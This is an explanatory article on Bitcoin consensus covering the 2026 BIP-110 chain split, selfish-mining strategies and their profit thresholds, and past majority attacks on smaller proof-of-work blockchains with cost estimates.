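BIP-110 was a soft fork, so a hashrate majority could have imposed it on everyone. It would have activated early if 55 percent of the blocks in a 2,016-block period had signalled support, whereas earlier soft forks had required 95 percent. Lopp objected before the split that Bitcoin is not a democracy in which a simple majority can overwhelm the minority. That may be right as a norm for changing the rules, but the software lets a simple majority of hashrate impose a stricter rule.

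If too few miners signalled, nodes running BIP-110 would reject every non-signalling block from number 961,632 onwards. Supporters expected this deadline to persuade miners, because signalling costs almost nothing, while a miner who doesn't signal could lose a block reward if the enforcing side wins. They predicted that once 30 or 40 percent signalled, the rest would follow within days. This argument depends on the enforcing side having a real chance of winning, and orangesurf (2026), who ran a monitor of the proposal, saw little chance of that. The enforcing chain would probably have less work, so other miners had little reason to fear losing rewards to it. The split would persist because enforcing nodes would reject the other chain even if it had more work.

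Support peaked at 51 of 2,016 blocks, or 2.5 percent, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. All 51 came from Ocean. On 8 August, the pseudonymous developer b10c watched the split through more than 50 nodes, and b10c's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026) gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:33 | Miners find block 961,631, the last that both sides accept |
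| 19:36 | A miner finds a block 961,632 that does not signal |
| 20:12 | BIP-110 miners find a rival block 961,632 that does |
| 20:19 | The pool F2Pool extends the non-signalling branch to 961,633 |
| 21:49 | The signalling branch reaches 961,633, with the other already at 961,638 |

Ordinary nodes accepted both branches as valid and followed the one with more work. If the signalling branch had taken the lead, they would have switched to it and the other miners would have lost their rewards. But even if all of Ocean's miners, with about 3.4 percent of the hashrate, had mined on that branch, its chance of ever overtaking from five blocks behind would have been about two in a billion.

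The branch started with Bitcoin's mining difficulty, which would not adjust until miners had found more than 2,000 further blocks. Finding that many takes about two weeks with all of the old hashrate, 20 weeks with a tenth of it and 200 weeks with a hundredth. LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, cited an early estimate of 350 days. Dashjr later calculated about 25 years, assuming that 0.15 percent of the old hashrate remained. With that little hashrate, miners would have had only about a one-in-5,000 chance of finding two blocks in the first two and a quarter hours, as they did, so the branch probably had more at the start and lost most of it.

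Both blocks came from a group called Roughnecks, which stopped mining about six hours after the second, then reversed that decision the next day. Ocean moved its miners back to the main chain and promised about 0.3 bitcoin to those whose machines it had pointed at the branch without their knowledge. The price of bitcoin barely moved. On 10 August, 3,125 of the 27,046 nodes in one public count were still stuck at block 961,633 and could not detect new payments.

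### Two accounts of which chain was valid

According to Dashjr's *Draft BIP*, the new rule took effect at block 961,632 and nearly all miners deliberately broke it. He says this made their blocks invalid, and that the miners attempted a "hostile hard fork" by building on them. He calls the miners' branch "Spamcoin" and the branch that enforces the rule Bitcoin.

On Bitcoin's development mailing list the day after the split, the developer Mark Erhardt, who writes as Murch, argued that BIP-110 had failed to win adoption and that its nodes had "relegated themselves" to a chain of two blocks, which he considered a separate coin. Tonoski (2026), in *BIP 110*, replied that the proposal had activated at the block it specified, and that an estimated 18,000 nodes did not reject it. He also quoted Nakamoto's remark that honest nodes outpace attackers as long as they control the most CPU power. That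 remark does not support his case, because BIP-110's supporters controlled almost none of that power.

Proof of work cannot settle the disagreement, because each node counts work only on blocks it already considers valid. A BIP-110 node was following its rules correctly when it ignored a branch hundreds of blocks longer. But Dashjr's charge of a hard fork is difficult to defend, because the majority's blocks would have been valid under the rules every node applied a day earlier. The people running BIP-110 nodes had added a rule, as they were free to do, but others had no duty to adopt it.

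The number of nodes doesn't settle the question either. The public count includes only nodes that accept incoming connections, so it may not contradict Tonoski's higher figure. But Lopp points out that node counts are easy to inflate, the problem that led Nakamoto to reject voting by IP address.

### Changing the puzzle

Dashjr's side then made its own hard fork. Its branch had grown slowly to block 961,639, eight blocks after the split. From the next block onwards, the branch replaced Bitcoin's hash function with BLAKE2b. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot compute BLAKE2b, so they cannot mine on the new branch.

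The developers cut the number of guesses needed for the first new block by a factor of about four million, which ended the branch's wait for the difficulty adjustment. Changing the puzzle also removed the threat of a majority attack by Bitcoin's miners. Under the old puzzle, anyone with slightly more hashrate than the branch, perhaps a few thousandths of Bitcoin's, could have mined signalling blocks there and orphaned everyone else's. Dashjr wrote that the miners who had left could have overwhelmed the remaining chain "at will".

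The developers also tried to stop anyone from getting a head start. According to the social-media post *Is Luke Dashjr preparing a new cryptocurrency?*, they used a block from a test network to choose the new puzzle semi-randomly, so that established miners could not prepare. The first BLAKE2b block had to include a *New York Post* headline from 30 August, so nobody could have finished mining it before that date.

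Changing the puzzle is a drastic defence against a majority attack because it makes everyone's machines worthless on that blockchain, not only the attacker's. Ohm spoke of a proposal to "fire the miners", but many machine owners had let their pool choose a branch for them. In *Bitcoin BLAKE2B Chain Split Changes*, a discussion on a Bitcoin Cash forum, one participant argues that ownership of Bitcoin's machines is decentralised. If so, changing the puzzle punishes thousands of owners for the decisions of a few pools.

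A new puzzle also leaves the blockchain with very little hashrate at first, so a majority of it is cheap. Bitcoin Gold, another branch of Bitcoin, switched in 2017 to a puzzle that ordinary graphics cards could solve, and an attacker with a majority made double spends on it the following year. BLAKE2b has a similar weakness, because companies have sold specialised machines for it since 2018 for use on another blockchain, Sia. If these machines can be adapted to the new branch's block format, their owners could quickly gain a majority of its hashrate.

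Threatening to change the puzzle may be more useful than changing it. Bitcoin mining machines have almost no other use, so a miner who has spent billions on them has a strong reason not to provoke users into leaving. An attacker who rents machines for a day has much less to lose.

### What a branch needs to survive

Anyone can stop following a hashrate majority by running software with different rules, and no amount of mining can force them back. Miners also depend on users for their income, because the coins they earn are worth only what somebody will pay. Manning's *Bitcoin upgrades*, a textbook chapter, concludes that the "economic majority" of users ultimately decides the rules. If the large exchanges had accepted only BIP-110 coins in August, most miners would probably have switched within hours, since the coins they were mining would have been hard to sell.

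BIP-110 had no such support. Its largest corporate backer was Ocean, one of the smallest mining pools, and Ocean's leaders described the campaign as the personal opinion of Dashjr and a colleague. Todd, who had opposed the proposal throughout, wrote that it could have succeeded if most economic actors had wanted it. He estimated the cost of mining the branch at about $43,000 a day, the amount 0.15 percent of the hashrate would have earned on the main chain.

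LCX explained that selling the branch's coins was risky at first because both chains accepted the same payments. A buyer could copy the seller's signed payment onto the main chain and collect real bitcoin as well.

According to Bitcoin News, Dashjr has since left Ocean, which continues to mine the main chain. In his draft, he describes the BLAKE2b rules as already in force and promises further documents, so development continued after the restart. It is unclear how much hashrate or trade the branch has in December 2026. Lopp predicted that no sizable exchange would list its coin, because exchanges want trading volume or a large fee and he expected the branch to offer neither.

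## Selfish mining: how a minority can earn more than its share

A miner with most of the hashrate can orphan everyone else's blocks and collect every reward. A smaller miner can do a weaker version of this, known as selfish mining, by keeping new blocks secret and releasing them when they will make other miners' work worthless. Both sides lose blocks, but if the others lose proportionally more, the selfish miner's share of the rewards exceeds its share of the hashrate. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a third of the hashrate is always enough to profit from selfish mining, and that a well-connected miner needs less. Most people had assumed that a miner with less than half of the hashrate could do no better than follow the rules.

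### The strategy state by state

Suppose Alice now wants block rewards instead of Bob's money. She controls a share α of the hashrate. All other miners are honest, meaning they publish every block immediately and build on the longest branch they know of. Alice's decisions depend only on her lead, the number of blocks by which her secret branch is ahead of the public one.

| Alice's lead | If Alice finds the next block | If an honest miner finds the next block |
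|---|---|---|
| None | She hides it and leads by one | She starts mining on top of it, and nobody loses work |
| One | She hides it and leads by two | She publishes her hidden block at once, which creates a tie |
| Tie | She publishes it and earns two rewards; the honest block becomes an orphan | The new block extends one of the tied blocks, and the other becomes an orphan |
| Two | She hides it and leads by three | She publishes both hidden blocks and earns two rewards; the honest block becomes an orphan |
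| Three or more | She hides it and her lead grows by one | She publishes her oldest hidden block and her lead shrinks by one; the honest block will become an orphan |

Alice risks losing work only when her lead is one. If an honest miner then finds a block, two blocks compete at the same height. Alice mines on hers, and each honest miner mines on whichever block it received first. The tie share, γ, is the fraction of honest hashrate that mines on Alice's block. With probability α, Alice finds the next block and wins both rewards. With probability γ(1 − α), an honest miner finds it on top of Alice's block, and each side earns one reward. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, and Alice's block becomes an orphan.

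Once Alice's lead reaches two blocks, she is safe. The honest miners don't know that the branch they are extending is already losing. Because Alice has less than half of the hashrate, her lead eventually shrinks. When an honest block cuts it from two to one, she publishes everything, and all miners switch to her branch because it is one block longer.

### The revenue formula and the profit threshold

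If Alice has 40 percent of the hashrate (α = 0.40) and no honest miner builds on her block in a tie (γ = 0), then in the long run she has no lead 41 percent of the time, a one-block lead 16 percent, a tie 10 percent, a two-block lead 11 percent and a longer lead 22 percent. Out of every 1,000 blocks found, Alice finds 400 and loses 59 of them in ties. The honest miners find 600 and lose 236, including 39 in ties and 197 that they add while Alice is at least two blocks ahead. The accepted chain therefore gains 341 of her blocks and 364 of theirs. This gives Alice 48.4 percent (341/705) of the accepted blocks with 40 percent of the hashrate.

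Eyal and Sirer's general formula for the selfish miner's share of accepted blocks is:

[α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

Selfish mining is profitable when this exceeds α. The threshold is easier to find by counting orphans. Alice finds a fraction α of all blocks, so she earns more than her share if less than a fraction α of the orphans are hers. In the example, α is 40 percent and only 59 of the 295 orphans, or 20 percent, are hers.

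With γ = 0, we can count the orphans that result, on average, each time Alice hides a first block:

- Alice loses that block if honest miners find the next two, which has probability (1 − α)².
- The honest miners lose one block if they find the next one and Alice finds the one after, which has probability α(1 − α).
- If Alice finds the next block, which has probability α, the honest miners lose (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) blocks on average before she publishes. At α = 0.40 this is three blocks.

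Setting Alice's fraction of these orphans equal to α gives (1 − 2α)² = α², and so α = 1/3. The same calculation with ties included gives Eyal and Sirer's threshold:

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

The threshold is one third at γ = 0, one quarter at γ = 1/2 and zero at γ = 1. In the last case, all honest miners build on Alice's block in every tie, so she never loses a block and can profit at any size.

### Income before and after the difficulty adjustment

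The 48.4 percent is Alice's share of accepted blocks, but she pays for electricity by the hour. On Bitcoin, a miner with 40 percent of the hashrate normally earns about 57.6 block rewards a day. When Alice starts selfish mining, she still finds as many blocks, but about 8.5 of them a day become orphans, so her income falls by 15 percent. Her share rises only because the honest miners' income falls further, by 39 percent.

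Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, proved that no strategy is more profitable than honest mining before the difficulty adjusts. Alice's machines find a fixed number of blocks a day on average, and hiding blocks can only reduce the number that earn a reward. They therefore describe selfish mining as an attack on the difficulty adjustment, which counts only accepted blocks. In the example, 2,016 accepted blocks take about 20 days instead of 14. The software reacts as if miners had switched off machines, and makes the puzzle about 30 percent easier. The chain then grows by 144 blocks a day again, and Alice earns 69.7 of them. She recovers her initial losses about 34 days after she started.

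Smaller miners take longer to break even. According to Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, a miner with 10 percent of the hashrate and γ = 0.9 breaks even after about ten weeks, and one with 1 percent and γ = 0.99 after nearly two years. A miner also needs enough capital to survive until the difficulty adjustment. In an example from *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020), a selfish miner can pay about 65 percent more for electricity after the adjustment than before it without making a loss.

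The objection shows that selfish mining is slow and costly to start, but after the first difficulty adjustment the condition for profit is still exactly Eyal and Sirer's. Negy, Rizun and Sirer proposed a variant, intermittent selfish mining, in which the miner mines selfishly for one difficulty period, then honestly for the next while the puzzle is easy. *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) describes one numerical study's treatment of this strategy's profitability as confused. But Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas give a profit for a large enough miner. With 40 percent of the hashrate and γ = 0, Alice would earn about 975 rewards in the 20 selfish days and 806 in the ten honest ones, or 59.9 a day. This is 4 percent more than she would earn by always mining honestly. The break-even share for this strategy is about 36.5 percent.

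Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also proposed a remedy: count orphans when setting the difficulty. Miners would include the headers (short summaries) of orphan blocks in their own blocks as evidence. In the example, the software would count 844 orphans alongside the 2,016 accepted blocks, detect that the hashrate had not changed, and leave the puzzle as hard as before. Alice would keep earning 15 percent less than an honest miner for as long as she mined selfishly.

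### Whether other miners would join

Eyal and Sirer argued that a profitable selfish pool would grow until it had a majority. Other miners would join to earn more, and existing members would welcome them because a larger pool earns more per machine. If so, the profit threshold would matter far more than any extra rewards, because a pool that passed it would be on its way to controlling the blockchain.

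Their premises about income are correct. Suppose Carol has 1 percent of the hashrate and a selfish pool has 40 percent, with γ = 0. After the difficulty adjusts, Carol earns about 1.21 percent of all rewards inside the pool and 0.86 percent outside it. If the pool has 45 percent, she earns 1.45 percent inside and 0.63 percent outside, so the incentive to join strengthens as the pool grows. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco found a mistake in Eyal and Sirer's proof that members would accept newcomers. The proof showed that the pool's revenue rises faster than its size, but existing members gain only if revenue per unit of hashrate rises. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco found that this stricter condition always holds.

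The losses before mining difficulty adjusts do not stop the pool from growing either. During the first difficulty period, everyone earns less than before the attack, but Carol still earns about 40 percent more inside the pool than outside. Miners therefore have an immediate incentive to join a selfish pool that is already running, even though starting one means weeks of losses.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that nobody else reacts. Miners can join a selfish pool only if they know about it, and Grunspan and Pérez-Marco point out that the whole network would then know too and would very probably take countermeasures. Users could change the software, as they can against a majority. Carol also earns her rewards in bitcoin, and Eyal and Sirer themselves expected that control by a single entity would deter many users, which could lower the price. If the price fell by a third, Carol would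 earn less than she did before the attack, even with 40 percent more bitcoin.

There is little evidence so far for the snowball. Nayak, Kumar and colleagues report in *Stubborn Mining* that Bitcoin's largest pool held over 40 percent of the hashrate for most of 2014 and briefly more than 51 percent, yet nobody had observed selfish mining. They suggest that pools feared getting caught, since several services were watching for it and an attack that ended within two weeks would lose money. The best-known case since is the 2025 campaign against Monero, a much smaller blockchain.

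The pool's growth would also slow once it had half the hashrate. A majority pool can already take every reward, so each new member reduces the existing members' income. With 1 percent of the hashrate, Carol would earn 1.96 percent of the rewards in a pool with 51 percent, but only 1.67 percent in a pool with 60 percent. Eyal and Sirer therefore expected the pool to stop accepting members once it had a majority, though by then it would have all of a majority's powers.

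### How many ties a selfish miner can win

The threshold depends heavily on γ, which is hard to measure. Alice publishes her block only after she hears of an honest one, but Eyal and Sirer described how hers could still arrive first. She adds many computers to the network that do no mining. When one of them receives an honest block, it passes on Alice's instead. In 2013, Eyal and Sirer concluded that γ could be close to 1 and the threshold close to zero. The later journal version, *Majority Is Not Enough*, is more cautious and says that nothing in the protocol guarantees a low γ.

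Nayak and colleagues estimated γ from the sizes of the mining pools in May 2015, treating the largest pool, with 21 percent of the hashrate, as the attacker. If it could win every race between other pools, γ would be 0.92. But large pools often send blocks directly to one another. If the attacker could win only the races between large pools and smaller miners, γ would be 0.45. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, selfish mining becomes profitable above about 7 percent of the hashrate in the first case and 26 percent in the second, so the pool could profit only in the first.

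Eyal and Sirer proposed a small software change that makes each miner choose at random between branches of equal length instead of preferring the first to arrive. This fixes γ at one half however well connected the attacker is, which raises the guaranteed threshold from zero to one quarter. Miners can adopt the change one at a time, without a hard fork.

*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) found that under the random rule, the threshold for profitable selfish mining is 23.21 percent of the hashrate, not 25, if the miner uses the best strategy. Under the existing rule, Alice can create a tie only if she already has a block ready when the honest one appears. Under the random rule, she can fall behind, catch up later and still attract half of the honest miners. The random rule also helps a badly connected attacker whose γ would otherwise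 be zero, because it raises γ to one half and lowers the threshold from about a third to 23.21 percent.

### Better strategies and the effect of delay

Sapirshtein and colleagues looked for the strategy that earns the largest share of accepted blocks against honest miners. After each new block, Alice can abandon her branch, publish enough of it to win, publish just enough to tie, or wait. Her best choice depends on the lengths of both branches and on whether the honest miners are already split.

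This is hard to solve because Alice wants to maximise a ratio, her blocks divided by all blocks, while standard methods maximise a sum. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guess a value ρ for her best possible share. They give Alice 1 − ρ points for each of her accepted blocks, subtract ρ for each honest one, and compute the strategy with the highest average score. If that score is positive, Alice can get a share above ρ and the guess was too low; if it is negative, the guess was too high. They adjust ρ until the highest average score approaches zero.

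The best strategy improves on Eyal and Sirer's mainly by having Alice give up later. In their strategy, she abandons her branch as soon as the public one is longer. With 35 percent of the hashrate and γ = 0, she does best to keep mining on a one-block branch when the public one has two blocks, and to give up only when it has three. But the gain is small. A miner with exactly one third of the hashrate earns 33.7 percent of the blocks instead of 33.3, and one with 47.5 percent earns 80.2 percent instead of 78.3. With γ = 0, the best strategy lowers the threshold to about 32.9 percent, according to *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023).

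These results assume that blocks spread instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues also argued that with any network delay, the threshold disappears and every miner can gain by sometimes breaking the rules. They sketch a proof based on accidental forks. Suppose Alice has been mining honestly and has a branch of k − 1 blocks, all hers, while the public branch has k. Under the rules, she must abandon her branch and lose its rewards. If k is large enough, even a small chance of finding two blocks in a row is worth more than what she gives up by trying.

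This profit has almost no practical value for a small miner. With 10 percent of the hashrate, Alice has about a 1 percent chance of finding the next two blocks. By Sapirshtein and colleagues' inequality, she should try only if she has at least nine blocks of her own on the losing branch, which will almost never happen by accident. A threshold of zero means that perfect honesty is never quite the best strategy, but it doesn't imply that a miner of any size can do noticeable harm.

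Selfish mining also makes double spends cheaper. When an ordinary double spend fails, Alice loses the rewards for the blocks on her secret branch. But if selfish mining is at least as profitable for her as honest mining, she loses nothing by hiding blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that she can regularly make payments and include a conflicting payment in each secret branch. Most attempts fail, but sometimes a recipient hands over the goods before she publishes the branch. More confirmations lower the risk from each attempt, but they don't stop her from trying again. These attempts become free at the selfish-mining threshold, which is far below half of the mining power.

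### Stubborn mining and isolated miners

Nayak and colleagues independently found that Alice should often give up less easily, and called such strategies stubborn mining. When her lead falls from two to one, she can publish only enough blocks to tie instead of taking a certain win, so that some honest miners go on wasting work. When she finds a block that would break a tie in her favor, she can hide it and carry on mining. She can also keep mining on her own branch when it is one block behind. The best combination depends on α and γ. In simulations with α = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, it earned about 65 percent of the accepted blocks, against 56 percent for Eyal and Sirer's strategy and 40 percent for honest mining.

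Alice can do better if she also controls what some other miners see. In an eclipse attack, she takes over all of a victim's connections to the network and decides which blocks get through. Suppose she has 30 percent of the hashrate and isolates miners with another 20 percent. If she blocks everything they find, only her 30 percent and the others' 50 percent still compete, so her effective share is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. This puts her above the one-third threshold without adding any hashrate. If she had 40 percent and isolated 21 percent, she would have more than the remaining 39 percent and could carry out an ordinary majority attack on them.

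Alice can instead show the victims her secret branch and accept the blocks they add to it, so that they become selfish miners without knowing it. Nayak and colleagues found that the victims often earn more than they would on a normal network, and up to twice as much when they and Alice together have close to half the hashrate. Victims who earn more may have little reason to look for the attack or defend against it.

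Alice's own hashrate therefore understates her power if she can also cut off or redirect someone else's. In the first case, she owns 30 percent of the world's machines but has 37.5 percent of the effective hashrate.

### Transaction fees

Eyal and Sirer's calculation treats every block as equally valuable. But miners also collect fees, which vary from block to block and will matter more as Bitcoin's new-coin reward halves every four years. *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) gives an example from 22 August 2024, when users rushed to lock up coins in a new service called Babylon and fees rose from 0.14 to 9.5 bitcoin between one block and the next. For seven blocks, fees averaged 9.6 bitcoin, about three times the fixed reward of 3.125.

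Varying rewards help Alice, a selfish miner, because she can choose which blocks to risk. A block found seconds after the previous one contains few fees, so she loses little if it becomes an orphan. She can hide such blocks and publish valuable ones immediately. Carlsten and colleagues studied this strategy in 2016 for a future in which miners earn only fees. Bar-Zur and colleagues later combined the fixed reward with occasional very large fees, and found that selfish mining could be profitable at lower shares of mining power than with fixed rewards alone.

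Bahrani and colleagues combine the fixed reward, steadily accumulating fees and random windfalls in one model. With γ = 0, adding ordinary fees to the fixed reward lowers the threshold for this kind of strategy from one third of the hashrate to roughly 26 percent. An attacker who aims for the windfalls can profit with less than 10 percent.

These figures depend on how often windfalls come and what miners know about them. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) argues that Bar-Zur and colleagues' model sets the threshold too low because it assumes miners know about high-fee payments that have not yet arrived, when real miners see only the payments already waiting. Events like Babylon are also rare and short, while a selfish miner normally needs weeks to profit. The 26 percent figure seems more useful for everyday conditions, and it is already below the 30 percent at which Harding wanted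 honest miners to start worrying.

### Selfish mining that looks like network delay

Fear of detection may have kept large pools honest, since an attack that became public could lower the price of the coins they earn. Ordinary selfish mining leaves a statistical trace. Accidental forks occur roughly independently, but a selfish miner with a long lead produces a run of orphans, one for each honest block the miner overrides. An observer who collects enough orphans can detect selfish mining, but can't necessarily identify the miner.

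Bahrani and Weinberg designed a strategy without this trace. Alice sometimes publishes a hidden block early, before an honest miner has found one at the same height. This gives up the chance to orphan an honest block, but she can adjust how often she publishes early so that every height has the same independent chance of a conflict. The pattern of orphans is then identical to that of an honest network with slightly longer delays. Bahrani and Weinberg proved that, with γ = 0, the strategy is profitable from 38.2 percent of the hashrate.

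Alice's profit is very small if she also wants the delays to look normal. Eyal and Sirer cited a rate of about one accidental fork per 60 blocks. If Alice has 40 percent of the hashrate and creates conflicts at that rate in a network that otherwise has none, Bahrani and Weinberg's formulas give her about 40.08 percent of the blocks. At the highest rate their strategy allows, 16 percent of all heights, she gets about 41.6 percent, well below the 48.4 percent from open selfish mining. A miner who accepts a high rate of conflicts can profit with as little as 35.9 percent of the hashrate. But about one height in eight would then have competing blocks, and people would at least ask why the network had become so slow.

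Bahrani and Weinberg consider only the pattern of blocks. Someone who also recorded when each block arrived might still notice that Alice's blocks appear suspiciously soon after honest ones. Bahrani and Weinberg doubt that any profitable strategy could also imitate natural timing, although miners can easily falsify the timestamps in their blocks.

Evidence from real blockchains is also hard to interpret. Bahrani and Weinberg discuss a study that claims to have detected selfish mining on five of them, including Bitcoin, because some miners found consecutive blocks more often than chance would predict. But honest miners who prefer their own block in an accidental tie would produce the same pattern. There is clearer evidence of a different kind of manipulation, since the pool F2Pool altered timestamps on Ethereum to earn extra rewards, which shows that at least one large pool has been willing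 to break the rules for money when it could do so quietly.

### The critical share for each kind of harm

The selfish-mining threshold is less sharp than the one at one half. If Alice uses Eyal and Sirer's strategy with γ = 0, she earns 32.7 percent of the blocks with 33 percent of the hashrate and 34.6 percent with 34 percent. Selfish mining becomes more profitable than honest mining at one third, but her income rises smoothly through that point. One half is a sharp threshold for rewriting old history, but honest miners can lose income well below it. A selfish miner with 40 percent of the hashrate can already reduce their income by about a seventh.

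The table covers the harms described so far. "No help in ties" means γ = 0.

| Harm | Critical share of hashrate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing coins or creating extra ones | No share is enough | Nodes check every block against the rules |
| Rewriting old history, censoring payments, taking every reward | 50% | About 49.8% with Bitcoin's network delay |
| Selfish mining that looks like network delay | 38.2% | No help in ties; 35.9% if many conflicts are acceptable |
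| Intermittent selfish mining | About 36.5% | No help in ties |
| Selfish mining with fixed rewards | 33.3% | No help in ties; about 32.9% with the best strategy |
| Selfish mining with ordinary fees | About 26% | No help in ties |
| Selfish mining when miners break ties at random | 25% | 23.21% with the best strategy |
| Selfish mining aimed at fee windfalls | Below 10% | In Bahrani and colleagues' model |
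| Selfish mining by a perfectly connected miner | Any share | All honest miners build on its block in a tie |
| Double-spend attempts at no cost | Same as for selfish mining | Each attempt may still be unlikely to succeed |
| Reversing a payment after six confirmations | No threshold | 16% chance of success with 30% of the hashrate, 49% with 40% |

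## Majority attacks on smaller blockchains and what they cost

Nobody has yet carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, but attackers have repeatedly rewritten the recent history of smaller proof-of-work blockchains. The usual victim is an exchange, where customers trade one coin for another. Fortune (2018) describes how this worked on Bitcoin Gold. The attacker deposits Bitcoin Gold, trades it for a different coin and withdraws that coin. The attacker then releases a secret branch of the Bitcoin Gold blockchain on which the deposit never reached the exchange. The exchange cannot recover the coin it paid out, because that payment is on another blockchain.

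### Attacks from 2018 to 2021

The economist Eric Budish compiled most of the depths and sums in this table from press reports and exchange statements. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) also lists two attacks on Bitcoin SV, in June and August 2021, but gives no depth or sum for either.

| Blockchain and date | Blocks replaced | Sum double-spent | Source of hashrate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
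| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 | Up to $18.6 million | Unknown | New puzzle |
| Vertcoin, October to December 2018 | Several reorganisations | About $100,000 | Unknown | New puzzle |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 | $1.1 million | Disputed | Coinbase paused transfers |
| Vertcoin, December 2019 | 603 | $29 | Rented | Bittrex had closed its wallet |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 14 and 15 | $72,000 | Rented | Binance lengthened its wait |
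| Bitcoin Gold, July 2020 | None (1,300 attempted) | None | Unknown | Checkpoint |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | $5.6 million | Probably rented | See next attack |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | $1.7 million | Probably rented | See next attack |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 | Unknown | Probably rented | Penalty for late branches |

The sums are the value of payments that were erased from the accepted chain, so the victims may have lost less. The total for May 2018 assumes that all 76 suspicious transactions from one wallet belonged to the attack. After the two attacks of January 2020, CriptoNoticias quoted the Bitcoin Gold team as saying that risk controls at exchanges had probably defeated at least one.

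The January 2019 attack on Ethereum Classic is the most disputed. This blockchain split from Ethereum in 2016 and kept the same mining puzzle. Coinbase, a large American exchange, noticed a deep reorganisation on 5 January and paused its customers' transfers. According to ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019), Coinbase then found eight more reorganisations that contained double spends and put the total double-spent at 88,500 coins, or about $460,000. The Hacker News (2019) reported that Coinbase later raised the total to 219,500 coins.

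Ethereum Classic's developers denied there had been an attack. Coinspeaker's *Coinbase Halts Ethereum Classic Transactions After the Network Comes Under Attack* quotes their suggestion that the chip maker Linzhi had been testing new machines and that the reorganisations were "most likely selfish mining". Linzhi denied any involvement, and the developers removed the post. Coinbase's account is more convincing because the exchange had found conflicting payments of the same coins, which selfish mining alone does not produce.

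Vertcoin's developers designed it to be mined on ordinary graphics cards and changed its puzzle whenever someone built a specialised machine for it. CoinDesk's *The Vertcoin Cryptocurrency Just Got 51% Attacked* reports Coinbase's estimate that the 2018 attacks cost users over $100,000. BreakerMag's *A 51% Attack Exposes Vertcoin’s Greatest Strength as a Fatal Flaw* credits Mark Nesbitt, a security engineer at Coinbase, with discovering the attacks. The developers changed the puzzle again afterwards, but a year later an attacker gained a majority under the new puzzle too.

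*Vertcoin (VTC) was 51% attacked*, which James Lovejoy published under the username metalicjames, gives the fullest account of that second attack. Lovejoy was then studying such attacks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 30 November 2019, a Vertcoin miner noticed a jump in prices on NiceHash, a marketplace where machine owners rent out their hashrate. Machines connected to NiceHash were also receiving work for Vertcoin blocks that nobody had published. At one point, the public chain had reached block 1,253,800 while the rented machines were working on block 1,253,804. Lovejoy warned Bittrex, the main exchange for Vertcoin, and the exchange closed its Vertcoin wallet.

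The attacker released the secret branch the next day anyway. Its 553 blocks replaced 603 blocks on the public chain, because nodes compare the total work in each branch, not the number of blocks. Vertcoin adjusts its difficulty after every block, so the attacker's faster mining had produced fewer but harder blocks. Bittrex required 600 confirmations, slightly fewer than the number of blocks replaced, so the attacker may have planned to rob the exchange and given up when it closed its wallet. metalicjames also considers sabotage and a demonstration as possible motives.

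### Profit and loss on an attack

The Vertcoin attack replaced 603 blocks. The attacker spent between 0.5 and 1 bitcoin on hashrate ($3,600 to $7,300 at the time), by metalicjames's estimate, and received 13,825 vertcoin in block rewards, worth about 0.44 bitcoin ($3,200). The attacker therefore lost between $400 and $4,100.

These figures also help to estimate the cost of the attack on Ethereum Classic on 1 August 2020. A block then paid 3.2 coins, worth about $7 each, so 3,700 blocks paid about $83,000. The Vertcoin attacker's rental bill was between 1.1 and 2.3 times the block rewards. If the same ratio held for Ethereum Classic, the account looks like this:

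| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rented hashrate | −$94,000 to −$188,000 |
| Block rewards | +$83,000 |
| Double-spent coins | +$5.6 million |
| Profit | About $5.5 million |

If the exchanges had caught the double spend in time, the attacker would have lost between about $11,000 and $105,000. The attacker also needed about 800,000 coins to deposit, and finding $5.6 million for them was probably harder than paying for the hashrate.

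Ethereum Classic usually adds 275 blocks an hour, so 3,700 blocks take about 13 and a half hours. The third attack that month replaced about a day's worth of blocks.

### A majority of the chain, a sliver of the hardware

These attacks were cheap because the attacker needed a majority of only one blockchain's hashrate, and far more hardware that could mine that blockchain was in use elsewhere. In January 2019, Ethereum had about 22 times as much hashrate as Ethereum Classic, according to BreakerMag's *The Ethereum Classic 51% Attack Is the Height of Crypto-Irony*, and its machines could mine either coin. An attacker who rented slightly more than 4.5 percent of Ethereum's hashrate could therefore outmatch all of Ethereum Classic's miners together and gain a majority on that blockchain.

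Monitoring the shares of Ethereum Classic's existing miners would have given no warning, because an attacker who rents machines has no share until the rental begins and more than half soon afterwards. The denominator in α counts only the machines currently mining the coin, not those that could switch to it.

Renting can also reduce the honest miners' hashrate. On Vertcoin's public chain, the difficulty fell sharply during the attack, and metalicjames suggests that the attacker had outbid honest miners for machines they normally rented. Suppose honest miners have 100 units of hashrate. An attacker who brings in machines from outside needs 100 units to match them, but one who rents machines the honest miners were using needs only 50, which leaves them with 50.

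Lovejoy's *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold* considers a coin insecure if its hashrate is low, if a larger coin uses the same kind of puzzle, or if there is a busy rental market for suitable machines. Specialised machines do not protect a coin if a larger coin uses the same machines. For example, Bitcoin SV uses the same hash function as Bitcoin, so a small fraction of Bitcoin's miners could overwhelm it. No larger coin uses Bitcoin's hash function, and in March 2020 Bitcoin's miners were reluctant to rent out any significant fraction of its hashrate.

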